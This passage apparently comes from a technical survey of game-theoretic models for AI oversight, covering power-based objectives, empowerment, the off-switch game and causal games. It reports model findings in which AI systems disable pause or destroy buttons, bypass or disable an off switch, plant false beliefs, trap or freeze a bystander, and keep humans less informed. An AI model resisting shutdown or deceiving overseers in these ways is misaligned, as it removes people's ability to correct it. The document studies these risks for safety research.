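An exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

The exponents ξ and η set how the robot trades off power between people and between times. A higher ξ makes the robot more averse to unequal power, and η above 1 makes it prefer power that stays fairly even over time. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. Losing that choice takes the person from 1 bit to 0, which raises their term in the sum, 1/X, from 1/2 to 1. Another person who already has at least 1 bit contributes at most 1/2, so no gain to that person can lower the sum by more than 1/2.

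But this protects a person's last choice only against gains to one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and the robot can take away the first person's choice to give the other two 3 bits each. The robot does so, because the sum of 1/X falls from 1.5 to 1.25. In general, if everyone else starts with at least 1 bit, a given ξ protects the last choice against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting it in a town of a thousand people requires a ξ of about 10, and in the whole world about 33. Such values are possible, but they make the robot consider almost only the least powerful person.

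### What a robot with this objective would do

Heitzig and Potham work through several small games to see what else the objective encourages. Some of the results are attractive. In one game, the robot has to decide how often to ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. If the person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot does best by asking for confirmation twice. That raises the value of each goal from 0.90 to about 0.99, allowing for the delay. The robot always obeys in the end, because otherwise the person would have had no choice.

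The result on menus is less reassuring than it first appears. A robot that simply maximised options would offer as many as it could, whereas this one takes account of people's mistakes. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3, a person is about 20 times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one, and with ζ = 2 the formula gives a menu of 19 options. The person picks the right option from that menu only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent from a menu of two, but the longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits against 0.86. Raising ζ to 10 would shorten the menu to two, so whether the robot overwhelms people with options depends heavily on a parameter that has no obvious correct value.

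Fairness also depends on details. The robot splits money or other resources equally between two people if their power in bits grows in proportion to what they receive, or more slowly. If power grows with the square of the resource, the robot can prefer to give everything to one person.

Other results are worrying for safety. In one game, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Like the charger game, this game has two lopsided equilibria. The robot can choose what the two people believe about each other. It does best by convincing each that the other will defect, because both then cooperate, each acting on a false belief. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the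 gap between what people believe about one another and what they do.

Suppose the robot can enable or disable each of two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it, and people have the equivalent of 100 options with its help and x options without it. If people would press each button with a probability of 1 per cent per step, a far-sighted robot usually enables only the pause button. It disables both if x is about 1 or less, that is, if people depend on it almost completely. If the chance that they would destroy it is only 0.1 per cent, it also enables the destroy button, but only when x is at least about 92, which means people would lose little without the robot.

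The robot can also end up more powerful than the people it serves. In another game, it opens a series of boxes of switches, most of which only the robot can read. It gives people the switches they can read, keeps the rest, and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches people can't use would only waste time. This outcome would be a failure under Turner's minimal design, but Heitzig and Potham's objective has no term for it.

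They also ran one simulation. A person stood behind a locked door in a small gridworld, and the robot's objective counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without information about where the person wanted to go. This is a good demonstration that the objective can produce useful help. The simulation had only one person, so it did not test how the robot weighs one person's power against another's.

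### Empowering one person among several

An assistant that serves only one person avoids the problem of aggregation, but other people are usually nearby. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, put a bystander into the kind of gridworld that researchers use to test helpful assistants. Their assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment, an older measure of control that involves no goals at all. It is the mutual information between what a person does over the next T steps and where the person ends up:

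E(s) = I(A_T; S_T | s)

If a person's actions lead reliably and equally often to k different places, their empowerment is log₂ k bits. Someone locked in a room with the key has more empowerment than someone locked in without it. The assistant has no access to the user's goal or policy, so it computes empowerment as though the user moved at random. Yang and colleagues also tested three simpler objectives, which were the variance, number, and entropy of the places the user might reach.

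The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, in some layouts after first collecting a key. They can stand on the goal together, and neither one's reward depends on the other's. This removes the joint rewards that drove much of the conflict in the earlier experiments, and leaves only physical interference. Neither person can move the boxes that stand about the grid. The assistant can, and its abilities differ among the four main layouts:

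- it walks around and can push or pull boxes next to it;
- it walks around and can only push them;
- it has no body and can move any box;
- it has no body, can move any box and can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

In all four layouts and with all four objectives, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment as it learned to increase the user's. In the first layout, it shut the bystander in by pushing a box into a hallway. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much, but the objective did not favor that option. The assistant that could only push helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. Where freezing was possible, the assistant used it increasingly often as training went on.

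Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the first layout by moving the key and the goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box into place. This proportion is a poor guide to how often the same thing would happen in a home or a hospital, because all 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The researchers had designed the layout to include a bottleneck, and the user began trapped in a corner. But the harm still occurred when the two people had different goals, so it doesn't depend on them wanting the same thing.

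To remedy this, the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment, a simple fix they expected to fall short. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's dropped significantly, and an assistant that does noticeably less for its owner may be hard to sell. Yang and colleagues leave open whether it would be better aligned, because that depends on whose interests it ought to serve.

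Adding up bits is also more permissive than Heitzig and Potham's formula. Suppose that pushing a box would raise the user from 1 bit to 4 and lower the bystander from 3 bits to 0.5. The sum rises from 4 to 4.5, so the joint assistant pushes the box. With ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's sum of 1/X goes from 0.625 to 0.77, which is worse, and their robot leaves the box alone. (This treats the two kinds of bits as interchangeable, which they are only roughly.)

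Both people in these experiments follow a fixed path-planning rule. The bystander can't object, ask for the box back or learn to keep away from the assistant.

### Limiting the power of others

In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023), each agent in a team tries to limit how much the others could hurt it. Agent j's power over agent i is the reward i would lose if j acted against it for one step and then returned to its normal behaviour. Agent i maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the average power the other agents have over it.

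Suppose the robot and the resident take turns at the charger. On her day, the resident gets 1 if she goes, but the robot could reduce that to 0 by turning up too, so its power over her is 1. If she stays at home, she gets 0.4 whatever the robot does, so its power is 0. If she subtracts λ times the robot's power from her payoff, going is worth 1 − λ, and she gives up her turn when λ is above 0.6. The robot then can't reduce her payoff, but she gets 0.4 instead of 1 on every day that it would have kept to the arrangement.

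Because the penalty depends on everyone's policies, Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't apply directly. Li and Dennis prove that one still exists by translating the penalty into another game, in which an adversary occasionally takes over one player's move.

They tested the idea in a cooking game in which two agents can share a nearby pot or use private pots further away. Sharing is faster, but either agent can ruin the other's soup with one wrong ingredient. Adding a power penalty to the reward lowered the team's score from 104.9 to 94.4 and the agents' power over each other from more than 200 to about 80. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The agents trained with the power penalty again scored about a tenth lower, and their average power fell from well over 100,000 to less than 140. Training agents on occasional sabotage instead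 of the power penalty did not reliably prevent the danger, because at a rate of one step in 10,000 they hardly ever experienced sabotage.

All the agents in the cooking game have the same reward, so the experiments cover accidents and sabotage within a team but don't show how the method would work between agents with different goals. The measure also counts every helper as a threat to the extent that it could withdraw its help or turn it into harm. That may be an advantage for people who live with a capable AI. Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest making a robot plan as though it might at any time start to act at random, or even to reduce people's power, so that people don't become too dependent on it.

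## What each player observes and believes

In most of the models so far, every player sees the whole state. At a real charger, the robot knows its battery level, but the resident has to guess. Such gaps are central to overseeing AI systems, because the person who can switch off an AI or who rates its work often hasn't seen everything the AI has.

A partially observable stochastic game represents these gaps. It has all the parts of a stochastic game, a probability distribution over starting states, and two additions for each player i:

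- a set of possible observations, Ωᵢ;
- an observation function Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that player i observes oᵢ after the joint action has led to state s′.

A player's policy can now depend only on its own past actions and observations. (If the players' observations are related in ways that the state and actions don't explain, the model needs one joint observation function instead of separate ones.)

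With a single player, this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP) mentioned earlier. The player keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where ∝ means that the player rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the player's history that matters for planning. With several players, this is no longer true.

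### Beliefs about beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) uses the tiger game to illustrate the problem. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and the player hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With one move left, opening a door is worthwhile only if the player is at least 90 per cent sure that it is the safe one. One growl is not enough, but two from the same side make the player about 97 per cent sure.

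In the two-player version, the tiger moves to a random side whenever either player opens a door, and nothing the players heard before then helps them locate it. The first player therefore has to judge whether the second is about to open a door, which depends on where the second player believes the tiger is.

A fixed-behaviour model would treat the second player's moves as random, with a 10 per cent chance of opening each door. This is a reasonable estimate for the last move if the first player knows nothing about the second's beliefs. But with two moves left and one growl heard, a first player who tracks the second's likely beliefs predicts a probability of about 97 per cent that the second will listen. This more accurate prediction improves the first player's plan.

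The charger example shows the same dependence. Suppose the robot's battery is low on half the days, and the robot goes to the charger only on those days. The resident can't see the battery, but an app on her phone shows a warning on 90 per cent of low-battery days and, by mistake, on 20 per cent of the others. With the original payoffs, she goes to the charger only if she thinks the probability that the robot will go is below 0.6.

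| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Battery low** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Battery full** | 0.10 | 0.40 |

After a warning, she puts the probability that the robot will go at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, so she stays at home. Without a warning, she puts it at about 0.11, so she goes. On one day in ten the app gives a false warning, and she stays at home even though the charger is free. The app still raises her average payoff from 0.5 to 0.62.

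Suppose a fault then makes the app show the warning every day. If she trusts it, she never goes and gets 0.4, less than she would get without the app. If she finds out about the fault, the warning gives her no information, so her estimate returns to 0.5 and she goes every day. A company could cause this fault on purpose to keep the charger free, and whether that is deception depends on its reasons as well as on her beliefs.

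Now suppose the robot has also found out, but neither knows that the other has. The robot expects her to believe the warnings and stay at home, so it starts going every day. She expects it to go only when its battery is low, so she goes every day too. Both are right about the app but wrong about each other's beliefs, so they collide every morning until one of them works out what the other knows.

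### Types and the common prior

The robot's best choice depends on what the resident believes, which depends on what she thinks the robot believes, and so on without end. Nobody can write down all these levels one by one. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided the need to by using the lottery over types described earlier in the definition of a Bayesian game, where a type can include a player's beliefs as well as its goals. He showed that the Nash equilibria of the game with this lottery provide equilibria for the original game.

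The table for the app is a lottery of this kind. The robot's types are "low" and "full", and the resident's are "warned" and "not warned". The table's four numbers determine the players' beliefs at every level. A warned resident assigns probability 0.82 to the battery being low. A robot with a low battery assigns probability 0.9 to her having been warned, and therefore to her having that belief. A warned resident assigns probability 0.82 to the robot having this belief about her, and the chain continues indefinitely.

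The table also shows that the behaviour assumed above is an equilibrium. A robot with a low battery expects the resident to go with probability 0.1, so it goes. With a full battery, it expects her to go with probability 0.8, so it stays. The robot's average payoff is 0.65, and both players do better than the 0.4 they get in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a space of types that, under mild technical conditions, represents every hierarchy of beliefs whose levels don't contradict one another. Zamir (2008), in *Bayesian Games*, calls it the universal belief space.

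The single lottery, now usually called the common prior, is the more questionable part of Harsanyi's approach. It implies that players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* distinguishes "consistent" games, which have a common prior, from "inconsistent" ones, which don't.

Suppose that before any warning, the resident thinks the robot's battery is low on 90 per cent of days and the robot thinks 50 per cent. Each knows the other's estimate and keeps its own. A single table can't have both figures as the total for its top row, so each player needs its own table, though the analyst can still describe both players with types. An AI system and a person who have learned about the world in very different ways may well disagree like this, so an analyst should have a reason for assuming a common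 prior.

### Interactive POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP describes the game from one player's point of view. Player i has beliefs over pairs (s, mⱼ), where s is the physical state and mⱼ is a possible model of the other player, j. The model can be a simple rule, such as choosing every action with equal probability, or a full type, which includes j's beliefs and reward function. With a full type, i assumes that j acts rationally given those beliefs and that reward function. Neither player can see or directly change the other's model. Each can influence the other's beliefs only through what the other observes.

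To update its belief, player i first works out what j would do under each model. It then predicts what j would observe and how j would revise its beliefs. Finally, it gives more weight to the combinations that fit what i has just observed.

If j's model contains beliefs about i, the nesting can again go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut it off:

- A level-0 player has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other player as noise, as in a fixed-behaviour model.
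- A level-1 player has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other player.
- A level-2 player has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on.

The calculation starts with the level-0 models and works upwards. It needs neither a common prior nor an equilibrium, but the analyst has to choose the level and the probabilities each player initially assigns to the other's models. The amount of computation rises quickly with the level. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces part of it by sampling.

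The choice of level can determine the result. In the charger example without the battery or the app, if each player is certain that the other reasons one level below it, a level-0 player goes because it expects the other to go half the time. A level-1 player stays because it expects the other to go, and a level-2 player goes because it expects the other to stay.

Two players at the same level always make the same choice, so they either collide or leave the charger idle. Players one level apart share it perfectly, whichever of them reasons more deeply. But a level-1 player and a level-3 player both stay at home.

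Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that a player that models others to only a limited depth may mispredict a more sophisticated player. Removing the limit would require each player to model the other's model of itself. This circularity also causes problems when players learn about each other.

### The off-switch game

Whether an AI system will let people turn it off can depend on what it believes about their reasons for doing so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can also switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her decision. Both players receive the same payoff:

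| | Human switches it off | Human lets it act |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot waits** | 0 | U |
| **Robot acts at once** | U | U |
| **Robot switches itself off** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

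Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she lets it act. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has no reason to fear being switched off, because she would do it only if the action were harmful.

The robot no longer defers if it models the human as part of the environment. Suppose it assumes that she presses the switch 40 per cent of the time, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it expects from acting at once, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that waiting can never be strictly best in such a model, because a random shutdown carries no information about U. The robot defers only because it believes that her choice reflects knowledge it lacks.

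The robot also has to believe that she chooses well. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with some fixed probability, and the payoffs are 10 and −10. A robot that thinks the action is probably good then waits only if her error rate is below the probability that the action is bad. In the example above, it would wait if she erred less than 40 per cent of the time. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good would override anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if she never makes a mistake that matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

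They also model a human whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more errors. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first is the value of the information in her decision, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her choice depends on U.

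*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts the same game into Harsanyi's form, with nature choosing U first. The model assumes that the robot's beliefs about U match the distribution nature draws from. Without this assumption, an overconfident robot may act when waiting would be better. Suppose the action is bad 40 per cent of the time, the robot believes it is bad 1 per cent of the time, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts at once because it expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5.5.

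Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that if designers make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, it defers more but becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot that could learn about U elsewhere might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself.

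### An off switch with private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. This assumption is least likely to hold for the AI systems that worry people most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops it. A state is drawn from a common prior, and the human and the AI each receive their own observation of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches off, as before. The two players still have the same payoffs, and the human is perfectly rational.

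In one example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

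If the assistant always asks first, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can achieve, so even an assistant that fully shares her goals bypasses the off switch half the time.

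Garber and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases. If the human's observations include everything useful in the AI's, it is optimal for the AI always to defer. If the AI's observations include everything useful in the human's, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, their examples show that deference can fall even as the human learns more or the AI learns less.

In a second version of the file example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is of type A or B:

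| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only when the version is 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the best plan is that the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, and she refuses only when the version is 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3. Seeing the full number helps only if she can tell which code the assistant is asking about, and she can tell because it asks only about code B.

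Limiting what the AI knows can also make it defer less. In another example, a programming assistant decides whether to fix the bugs in a person's code, and only she knows whether she is a novice or an expert. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. An assistant that can tell these cases apart defers to her when there are few or some. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few, so deference falls from two thirds of the time to one third.

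If the AI can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is again optimal. Partial communication can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI has three possible observations. It always defers if it can't send messages or if it has three messages to choose from, but with two messages it can defer arbitrarily rarely.

More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, so a drop in deference is not necessarily bad for the human. Garber and colleagues respond that a model's payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so an AI that maximises it without asking permission could do harm. I think the main lesson for a safety analysis is that how often an AI asks for permission is a poor measure of how well it serves people, and that making the human better informed doesn't guarantee that the AI will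 ask more often.

The results don't depend entirely on the human's sophistication. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusions from the fact that the AI has asked her, much like a low-level player in an interactive POMDP. Even then, the AI may defer less when she learns more. With this person, extra information can also lower the payoff, which could give the AI a reason to keep her less informed. All these games are small and built to make a point. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, and they leave players with different priors to future work.

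### What the evaluator believes the AI did

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, but a person can rate only what she thinks the AI did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it had only moved in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting such a rating to the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw, so her approval would count in favour of grasping.

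They describe each possible course of events ξ by the strengths of a list of features, λ_ω(ξ), such as how simple a program is. The evaluator gives each feature ω a weight R_ω, so the true value of ξ to her is

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) · R_ω

She sees an observation o and believes that the features have strengths ε_ω(o), which may be wrong. Her rating is therefore

G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R_ω

The learner knows λ, ε and the ratings, and has to find G.

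In one of their examples, an evaluator rates computer programs. The table shows which features she believes each program has. I added ratings for an evaluator whose weights are −10 for a security vulnerability, −3 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity.

| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
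| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Program D contains a vulnerability that she has missed, so its true value to her is −6. The learner can work out three of her weights from these ratings but not her weight for vulnerabilities, because she doesn't believe she has seen any. Any value for that weight would fit her ratings, including a large positive one that would reward insecure code.

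She then rates program E −6. E is like D, except that she notices the vulnerability in E, so the difference between the two ratings shows that her weight for vulnerabilities is −10. The learner can now correct the value of D from 4 to −6, even though she still hasn't noticed the vulnerability in D.

Lang and Forré prove a general condition for this to work. Two sets of weights fit the ratings equally well if their difference, R′, satisfies Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R′_ω = 0 for every observation o. G remains ambiguous only to the extent that such differences change it. The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the observations she rated. This can hold even if she is wrong about individual cases, provided her beliefs are varied enough.

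The learner can also need fewer ratings if it already knows something about her values. In an example about children's stories with four relevant features, three ratings are enough if the learner knows that a child's weights for scariness and moral lessons are exactly opposite.

The most demanding condition is that the learner knows both the true features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. To correct the rating of program D, it has to detect the vulnerability and know that the evaluator didn't detect it. Lang and Forré relax this condition by showing that the learner can use a different set of features, provided they can represent every combination of values and ratings that the correct model allows and leave no ambiguity of their own. They suggest taking these features from inside a capable AI model, and simulating the evaluator's beliefs by prompting or training the same model to think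 as she would.

They describe the simulation of her beliefs as the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's mistakes in its answers while its internal features still represent the truth. If that happened with program D, the learner would assume that she had seen the vulnerability and still rated the program 4. It would then conclude from the first four ratings that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities at all.

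## Causes, interventions and strategic responses

Many safety questions concern what would have happened if one player had acted differently. Suppose the robot has stayed home every morning for a month while the resident went to the charger. What would she have done today if the robot had gone too?

There are two reasonable answers. If the robot had simply turned up, she would have been there too, because she decides without knowing what it will do. If she had known in advance that it would go, she would have stayed at home. A stochastic game contains the payoffs for every joint action, and an analyst can use it to check that the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But it doesn't record what each policy responds to, so it can't be used to determine which answer is right. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) points out that game theorists usually present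 a game as something to solve and leave the method of solving it outside the model.

### Predictions, interventions and counterfactuals

Hammond and colleagues build on a hierarchy of three kinds of question set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The app that warns the resident about the robot's battery provides an example of each:

- **Prediction.** How likely is a low battery, given that the app shows a warning? The answer is about 0.82.
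- **Intervention.** How likely is a low battery if someone makes the app show a warning? The answer is still 0.5, because a warning doesn't drain the battery.
- **Counterfactual.** On a morning when a false warning kept the resident at home, would she have gone without it? She would. This question combines what actually happened with a change to it.

A Bayesian network is enough for predictions. It is a graph without loops in which arrows point to each variable from its "parents", the variables its probabilities directly depend on. The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the app, that is Pr(battery) · Pr(warning | battery).

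Modeling interventions also requires the arrows to run from causes to effects. An intervention then replaces the factor for one variable and leaves the other factors unchanged. For example, forcing a warning replaces Pr(warning | battery) with 1, so the probability of a low battery does not change.

### Influence diagrams and causal games

An influence diagram adds decisions and payoffs to a Bayesian network. In 2003, Koller and Milch introduced a version for several players, the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which has three kinds of variable:

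- chance variables, such as the battery level, which have a fixed distribution given their parents;
- decision variables, which each belong to one player and have no distribution until that player chooses a policy;
- utility variables, which give the players' payoffs.

An arrow into a decision means the player sees that variable before deciding. In the charger example with the app, the battery has arrows to the warning and to the robot's decision, and the warning has an arrow to the resident's decision. Both decisions have arrows to both payoffs. No arrow runs from the battery to the resident's decision because she can't see the battery.

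Once every player has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network with the distribution

Pr^π(v) = ∏ Pr(v | parents of V) · ∏ π_D(d | parents of D)

where the first product covers the chance and utility variables and the second covers the decisions.

Koller and Milch wanted a compact way to represent and solve games. Their diagrams also let an analyst work out from the graph alone which decisions depend on each other. One decision is strategically relevant to another if changing the policy at the first can make an optimal policy at the second no longer optimal. The robot's and the resident's decisions are strategically relevant to each other.

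The arrows between chance variables in a MAID only have to describe probabilities. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID whose arrows are causal, meaning that any choice of policies turns it into a causal Bayesian network.

### What a policy responds to

Hammond and colleagues then give every variable in the graph an extra parent, called a mechanism variable. For a decision, this is the player's policy, and for a chance or utility variable, it is the variable's distribution. The original variables take new values every morning, and the mechanism variables describe the rules that produce those values.

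Arrows between mechanism variables show what each policy responds to. In the original charger game, if both players choose best responses, the arrows are as follows.

| Mechanism | Arrow to the robot's policy? | Arrow to the resident's policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's payoffs | Yes | No |
| Resident's payoffs | No | Yes |
| Robot's policy | – | Yes |
| Resident's policy | Yes | – |

The resident's payoffs have no arrow to the robot's policy because a robot that knows what she will do does not need to know her payoffs. They still affect the robot indirectly, through her own policy. The two policies have arrows to each other. This loop is why the game can have several equilibria, and it violates the common assumption in causal modelling that a system's mechanisms are independent of one another. In a fixed-behaviour model, by contrast, the resident's policy has no incoming arrows.

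The arrows depend on how the players choose. Hammond and colleagues specify this with a "rationality relation" for each decision, which gives the set of policies a player might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. If the relations require best responses and each player has one decision, the combinations of policies that satisfy all the relations are exactly the Nash equilibria. Another relation could accept any policy within a small distance of the best. An analyst who draws the graph therefore has to state how the players are assumed to choose, which is easy to leave unstated in a stochastic game.

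An arrow means only that a policy would respond under some possible payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same graph as the charger game. But with its usual payoffs, each of the two suspects does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so neither suspect's policy responds to the other's.

### Interventions before and after policies are chosen

The two answers about the resident now correspond to two interventions. An intervention on the robot's decision comes after the players have chosen their policies, so she can't adapt to it. An intervention on the robot's policy comes before she chooses hers, and its effect reaches her through the arrow between the two policies. Starting from the equilibrium in which the robot stays and the resident goes, the results are:

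| Intervention | Resident's action | Robot's payoff | Resident's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go | 0.4 | 1 |
| Robot has to go, without her knowledge | Go | 0 | 0 |
| Robot has to go, and she knows first | Stay | 1 | 0.4 |

A secret test would suggest that sending the robot to the charger hurts both the robot and the woman, while an announced test would suggest that it helps the robot at her expense. Both results are correct, but only the announced test shows what would happen if the robot went every day and she came to expect it.

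"Before" and "after" refer to what the players know when they choose, not to the order of events. If the manufacturer secretly reprograms the robot on Saturday and the resident chooses her policy on Sunday, the intervention still counts as coming after her choice.

A game can have several equilibria, so a question about an intervention generally has a set of possible answers. In the charger game, secretly forcing the robot to go gives the resident 0, 0.16 or 0.4, depending on which of the three equilibria the players are in, which the analyst may not know. Announcing the intervention gives her 0.4 in every case, because she has only one best response to a robot that always goes.

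Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of the job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker went, and then decides whether to hire. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

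This game has three kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree, which gives the worker 5. In another, everyone goes, for an average of 3.5. In the remaining one, half of the hard-working workers go and none of the lazy ones do. The firm then hires all graduates and 80 per cent of the others, and the worker averages 4. The worker's average payoff after three kinds of event is:

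| Event | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|
| An observer sees that the worker went to university | 3.5 or 4 |
| Someone makes the worker go, without the firm's knowledge | Between −1.5 and 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of all workers, and the firm knows | 4.25 |

University attendance is evidence about a worker's temperament when the worker chooses to go, but not when the worker is forced to. The low figure of −1.5 comes from an equilibrium in which nobody normally goes and the firm would reject anyone who did. Under the lottery, the firm learns nothing from a degree, so it hires everyone. Someone who studied only the existing equilibria could not observe this response, because none of them includes a lottery.

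### What would have happened that morning

Counterfactual questions are harder, because the model has to keep the chance outcomes of the particular morning. Suppose the robot and the resident each go with probability 0.6, and today they collided. If the robot had stayed at home, the resident would have got 1, since she did go. But keeping the robot at home would give her 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 on average. The relevant figure for judging how much the robot's trip reduced her payoff today is 1.

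To calculate it, Hammond and colleagues use a structural causal game, in which separate background variables contain all the randomness and everything else follows from fixed functions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Make the change, and work out any policies that it affects.
3. Calculate the outcome in the changed model.

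In the job market's mixed equilibrium, a worker who didn't go to university is lazy with probability 2/3. If that worker had gone, the firm would have offered a job, and the average payoff would have been 5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2), or about 3.33. (Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer to this question, apparently overlooking what the worker's choice reveals about temperament.)

One difficulty that games add is that a policy of going 60 per cent of the time doesn't determine how a player produces that randomness, and different mechanisms can give different answers to counterfactual questions. Hammond and colleagues assume that a player randomises independently in each situation and under each policy.

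Second, a change that players know about may lead them to a different equilibrium. By default, Hammond and colleagues recompute every policy after the change. Suppose the resident has been going every day while the robot stays, and we ask what she would have got if staying at home had been worth 0.5 to her instead of 0.4. The changed game still has three equilibria, so the answer is 1 or 0.5, depending on which one the players reach. The calculation can't rule out that she would have lost the charger because of this small improvement at home. Hammond and colleagues also offer an alternative that keeps as much as possible from the actual world, including any policy that the change could not have affected. That seems closer to how people usually judge such questions, but it is more complicated to compute.

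### Interventions that only some players can see

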